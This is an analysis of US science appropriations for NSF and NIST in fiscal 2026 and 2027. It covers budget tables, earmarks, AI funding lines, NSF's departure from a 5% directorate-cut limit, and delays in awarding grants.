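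| Account (millions of dollars) | FY2025 | Final law | Final against FY2025 | Request | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NSF** | **9,060.0** | **8,750.0** | **−3.4%** | **3,903.2** | **9,000.0** | **7,000.0** |
| Research and Related Activities | 7,176.5 | 7,176.5 | 0 | 2,987.7 | 7,176.5 | 6,373.0 (with education) |
| STEM Education | 1,172.0 | 938.3 | −19.9% | 288.4 (inside the research account) | 1,000.0 | No separate sum |
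| Major Research Equipment and Facilities Construction | 234.0 | 251.0 | +7.3% | 251.0 | 350.0 | 251.0 |
| Agency Operations and Award Management | 448.0 | 355.0 | −20.8% | 355.0 | 444.0 | 355.0 |
| Office of the Inspector General | 24.4 | 24.2 | −1.0% | 18.0 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| National Science Board | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| **NIST** | **1,156.9** | **1,847.1** | **+59.7%** | **831.9** | **1,604.5** | **1,279.8** |
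| Scientific and Technical Research and Services | 857.2 | 1,249.2 | +45.7% | 707.2 | 1,006.6 | 980.0 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 175.0 | 0 | 0 | 175.0 | 175.0 |
| Manufacturing USA | 37.0 | 37.0 | 0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Construction of Research Facilities | 87.8 | 385.9 | +339.7% | 87.8 | 385.9 | 87.8 |
| **NIST without earmarks** | **1,156.9** | **about 1,184** | **+2.3%** | **831.9** | **1,197.2** | **1,008.2** |

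NSF lost $310 million, about 6% of the cut Trump had requested. Education lost $234 million and agency operations $93 million, while construction gained $17 million. Negotiators kept education as a separate account, as the Senate wanted, but gave it $62 million less than the Senate bill did. The overall cut is only 0.9% when measured against the $8,826 million that the White House let NSF use in FY2025.

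Congress accepted the requested $355 million for agency operations, the account that pays for running NSF and managing its grants. This cut the account by a fifth, while research funding stayed level.

The Congressional Research Service compares NSF's research account on the same basis in both years and finds no change. A widely used COSSA table shows a 14% cut, from $8,348.5 million to $7,176.5 million, because the first figure includes STEM education and the second does not. The table also lists education on its own line, so it counts education twice in FY2025, and its accounts for that year add up to about $10.2 billion instead of NSF's actual total of $9.06 billion.

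Total funding in the CJS bill rose by 0.2%, so the cut to NSF reflected Congress's priorities more than a general reduction in spending. Grants for state and local law enforcement, for example, rose by $400 million, and grants for community policing by $383 million.

The House bill would have given the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, the full $303 million that its head had linked to the global AI race. The final law provides $235 million. That is 23% more than in FY2025, but the increase is less than half of what was requested. If competition with China over AI had been the negotiators' main concern, they would probably have given the bureau more.

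### NIST's earmarks

Zhang (2026) reports in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*, written for the American Institute of Physics, that about $663 million of NIST's money is for earmarks. Subtracting that from the $1,847.1 million total leaves about $1,184 million, $27 million more than in FY2025.

Zhang also reports that NIST's own research funding fell by 1.5%. Combined with the account totals, that figure shows roughly where the earmarks are:

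| Account (millions of dollars) | Final law | Earmarks | Without earmarks | Change without earmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific and Technical Research and Services | 1,249.2 | about 405 | about 844 | about −13 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 0 | 212 | 0 |
| Construction of Research Facilities | 385.9 | about 258 | about 128 | about +40 |
| **NIST** | **1,847.1** | **about 663** | **about 1,184** | **about +27** |

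Although the research account appears to grow by 46%, NIST's laboratories therefore receive slightly less than before, and inflation makes the loss larger. Congress still refused more than nine-tenths of the $150 million cut that Trump wanted in NIST's research. All the new money for NIST itself is for buildings. The case for that spending is good, since reports in 2023 and 2024 described decaying facilities at NIST's sites in Maryland and Colorado.

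The Senate bill contained $407 million in NIST earmarks and the House bill $272 million, for a total of $679 million. The final figure is close to this total, so negotiators apparently kept most projects from both bills. Funding for these projects is more than twice the amount NSF lost.

### Money for AI

In the joint explanatory statement, negotiators told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI. That maximum is $4 million more than the Senate committee had proposed for the center, but NIST could spend less. The $55 million minimum is about 6.5% of NIST's own research funding. Earmarks in the same account came to more than seven times the AI minimum.

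The NAIRR pilot got $30 million, which was the Senate's figure and $5 million more than the House's. NSF also received the full $251 million it had requested for construction, which Zhang says covers a research supercomputer in Texas, Antarctic upgrades, and medium-sized projects.

The instructions that carried over from the two committee reports differed on technology. Besides its order to favor national security research, the House report encouraged NSF to use its Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (the technology directorate) to work more with companies. NSF leaders could cite that passage to justify moving money toward technology, or cite the Senate committee's reminder about basic research to justify protecting the older disciplines.

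The negotiators added an instruction that favored the Senate's view, telling NSF to distribute funding equitably and writing that "No directorate shall receive more than a 5 percent reduction" from its FY2024 level. COSSA links this limit to concern that the administration was singling out certain areas of research. The limit gave AI the same protection as biology or the social sciences.

### Which instructions had the force of law

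| Provision | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Total for each account | Text of the law |
| Ban on changing rates for indirect costs | Text of the law |
| Spending plans, and notice to appropriators before larger shifts of money between programs | Text of the law |
| 5% limit on cuts to any NSF directorate | Joint explanatory statement |
| Sums for NIST's AI work, CAISI and NAIRR | Joint explanatory statement |
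| Quarterly updates on NIST's maintenance backlog | Joint explanatory statement |

Agencies must obey the text of a law. They usually also follow the joint explanatory statement, because the same appropriators will write next year's bill, but courts do not normally enforce it. Zhang writes that the agency "is prohibited" from cutting a directorate by more than 5%, which is too strong for an instruction in the explanatory statement.

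The ban on changing rates for indirect costs mattered a great deal to universities. These costs include maintaining buildings and equipment, and the government reimburses part of them on top of a grant. NSF and the Energy Department were among the agencies that had tried to cap the rates in 2025, but courts had so far rejected the caps. Congress wrote the ban into the law itself. It could have done the same with the 5% limit but left that in the weaker document.

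### How NSF divided its research money

NSF could easily have met the limit by holding every directorate's funding steady, because its research account was the same size in FY2026 as in FY2024. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, a personal analysis from 1 December, finds that NSF's current spending plan instead increases the technology directorate's funding by 46%, from $618 million to $901 million. The plan cuts the other six research directorates by a combined $860 million, or 16%, and puts every one of them below the 5% floor.

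A 5% cut to all six directorates would have freed about $270 million. NSF moved $860 million, roughly three times as much as the negotiators had allowed. The social sciences lost 40%, biology 27%, the geosciences 22% and engineering 17%. The six also include computer science, the directorate that spends the most on AI. The technology directorate's gain accounts for only a third of the $860 million. Widder traces most of the rest to polar programs, mission support and a budget line called Integrative Activities.

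The cuts became public in June. *Science* magazine obtained a memo dated 18 June in which the head of a unit in mathematics and the physical sciences told staff that the unit's budget of about $260 million had fallen by 30%. According to *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, the cut would affect all its core programs as well as its centers and facilities. NSF declined to comment.

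Agency staff suspected that the money was going to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative in the technology directorate. X-Labs would pay teams $10 million to $50 million a year under contracts with milestones, outside the rules for ordinary NSF grants. Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets* reports that NSF officials expanded the program and brought its launch forward, even though the FY2026 budget contained no money for it. NSF has not explained the shift, so the connection is unconfirmed, though the growth of the technology directorate is consistent with it.

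NSF has defended its new direction in general terms. In a September letter, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026), who is performing the director's duties, argues that the agency should adapt because industry and philanthropy now play a larger part in research. The agency's plans include a "portfolio approach" to grants and "harnessing AI to accelerate discovery". Stone also promises more commitment to foundational research, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% cut to the directorates that fund most of it.

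The House report gives NSF some support, since it calls for more work on AI and more partnerships with companies. But it does not ask NSF to pay for these by cutting biology by a quarter, and the negotiators' 5% limit came later and was more specific. NSF followed the instructions that matched the administration's aims and disregarded the 5% limit.

### Unspent money

NSF was also slow to award grants. By 17 September 2026 it had awarded 6,200, compared with 8,600 by the same time a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). It had committed $6.3 billion, down 22% from $8.1 billion. That drop was about the size of the budget cut in the House bill that Congress had rejected.

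Estimates of the shortfall at the end of the fiscal year differ. AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026) puts the unspent money at $1 billion. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that NSF withheld $1.4 billion Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget. The two figures may measure different things, since money withheld from its intended purpose can still be spent on something else. Both are more than three times the $310 million that Congress cut.

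The late budget does not explain the delay. NSF's FY2025 funding became law on 15 March, seven weeks later in the year than the FY2026 law, and the agency still made many more grants. The cut to agency operations may have contributed, in which case Congress shares the blame. But a staff shortage would not explain why managers cut core programs by 30% or, as Widder reports, told program officers to withdraw grant recommendations already in the queue.

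NSF does not have to return the unspent money to the Treasury this year, so some of it may still reach researchers. But Scott Delaney, a co-founder of Grant Witness, which tracks these awards, told Quinn that the delay still means "fewer scientists doing less science". A laboratory that loses its staff while waiting for a grant can't easily make up the lost time.

It is harder to tell whether NIST followed its instructions. It does most of its research in its own laboratories, so grant counts are of little use. It is also unclear how much of the possible $10 million CAISI received.

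### The fiscal 2027 budget

Trump repeated most of his request in April 2026. He asked for $4 billion for NSF in FY2027, a cut of 54%, plus a separate $900 million for an icebreaker. AIP reports that the request would cut NSF's AI research by 32%, whereas the FY2026 request would have raised it by 3.1%. The AI cut was smaller than the cut to the agency as a whole, but the administration could no longer argue that a smaller NSF would fully maintain its AI work.

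The administration again proposed eliminating NIST's $175 million for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. It also proposed cutting $115 million from research and $41 million from construction, according to APS News (2026). Together these cuts equal 28% of NIST's FY2026 funding, excluding earmarks, the same share as in the previous request.

House appropriators again proposed $7 billion for NSF, now a cut of 20%. In a report first published on 1 May, Garisto (2026) quotes Cole Donovan of the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, who expected the numbers to get worse than the bill proposed as the White House budget office tried to control spending. NSF's unspent money five months later was some evidence for his prediction.

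Congress avoided another autumn shutdown by passing a continuing resolution early. The House cleared it on 1 September, and it funds agencies until 11 December, after the midterm elections, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026).

The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee did not publish its own draft until 12 November. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a modest increase for NSF. The committee majority's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $8.8 billion for NSF and $1.1 billion for NIST. The NIST figure looks like a small cut even without earmarks, though rounding makes its size uncertain.

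In that summary, Senate Republicans said the money for both agencies was needed to keep the United States ahead in AI, quantum information science and advanced manufacturing. AI had by then become a standard reason for funding NSF. The senators mentioned China only when discussing NASA, which they wanted to "win the race against China to the Moon". The large increase went to export controls. They proposed $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, 76% more than in FY2026, to protect American technology from foreign adversaries.

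The two chambers must now agree on a sum for NSF between $7 billion and $8.8 billion, and on how firmly to bind the agency to it. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported in November that both the funding and the protective language were unsettled. The foundation wants stronger limits on the administration's power to delay or redirect research money. After the experience of FY2026, a 5% limit that appears only in an explanatory statement would offer little reassurance.
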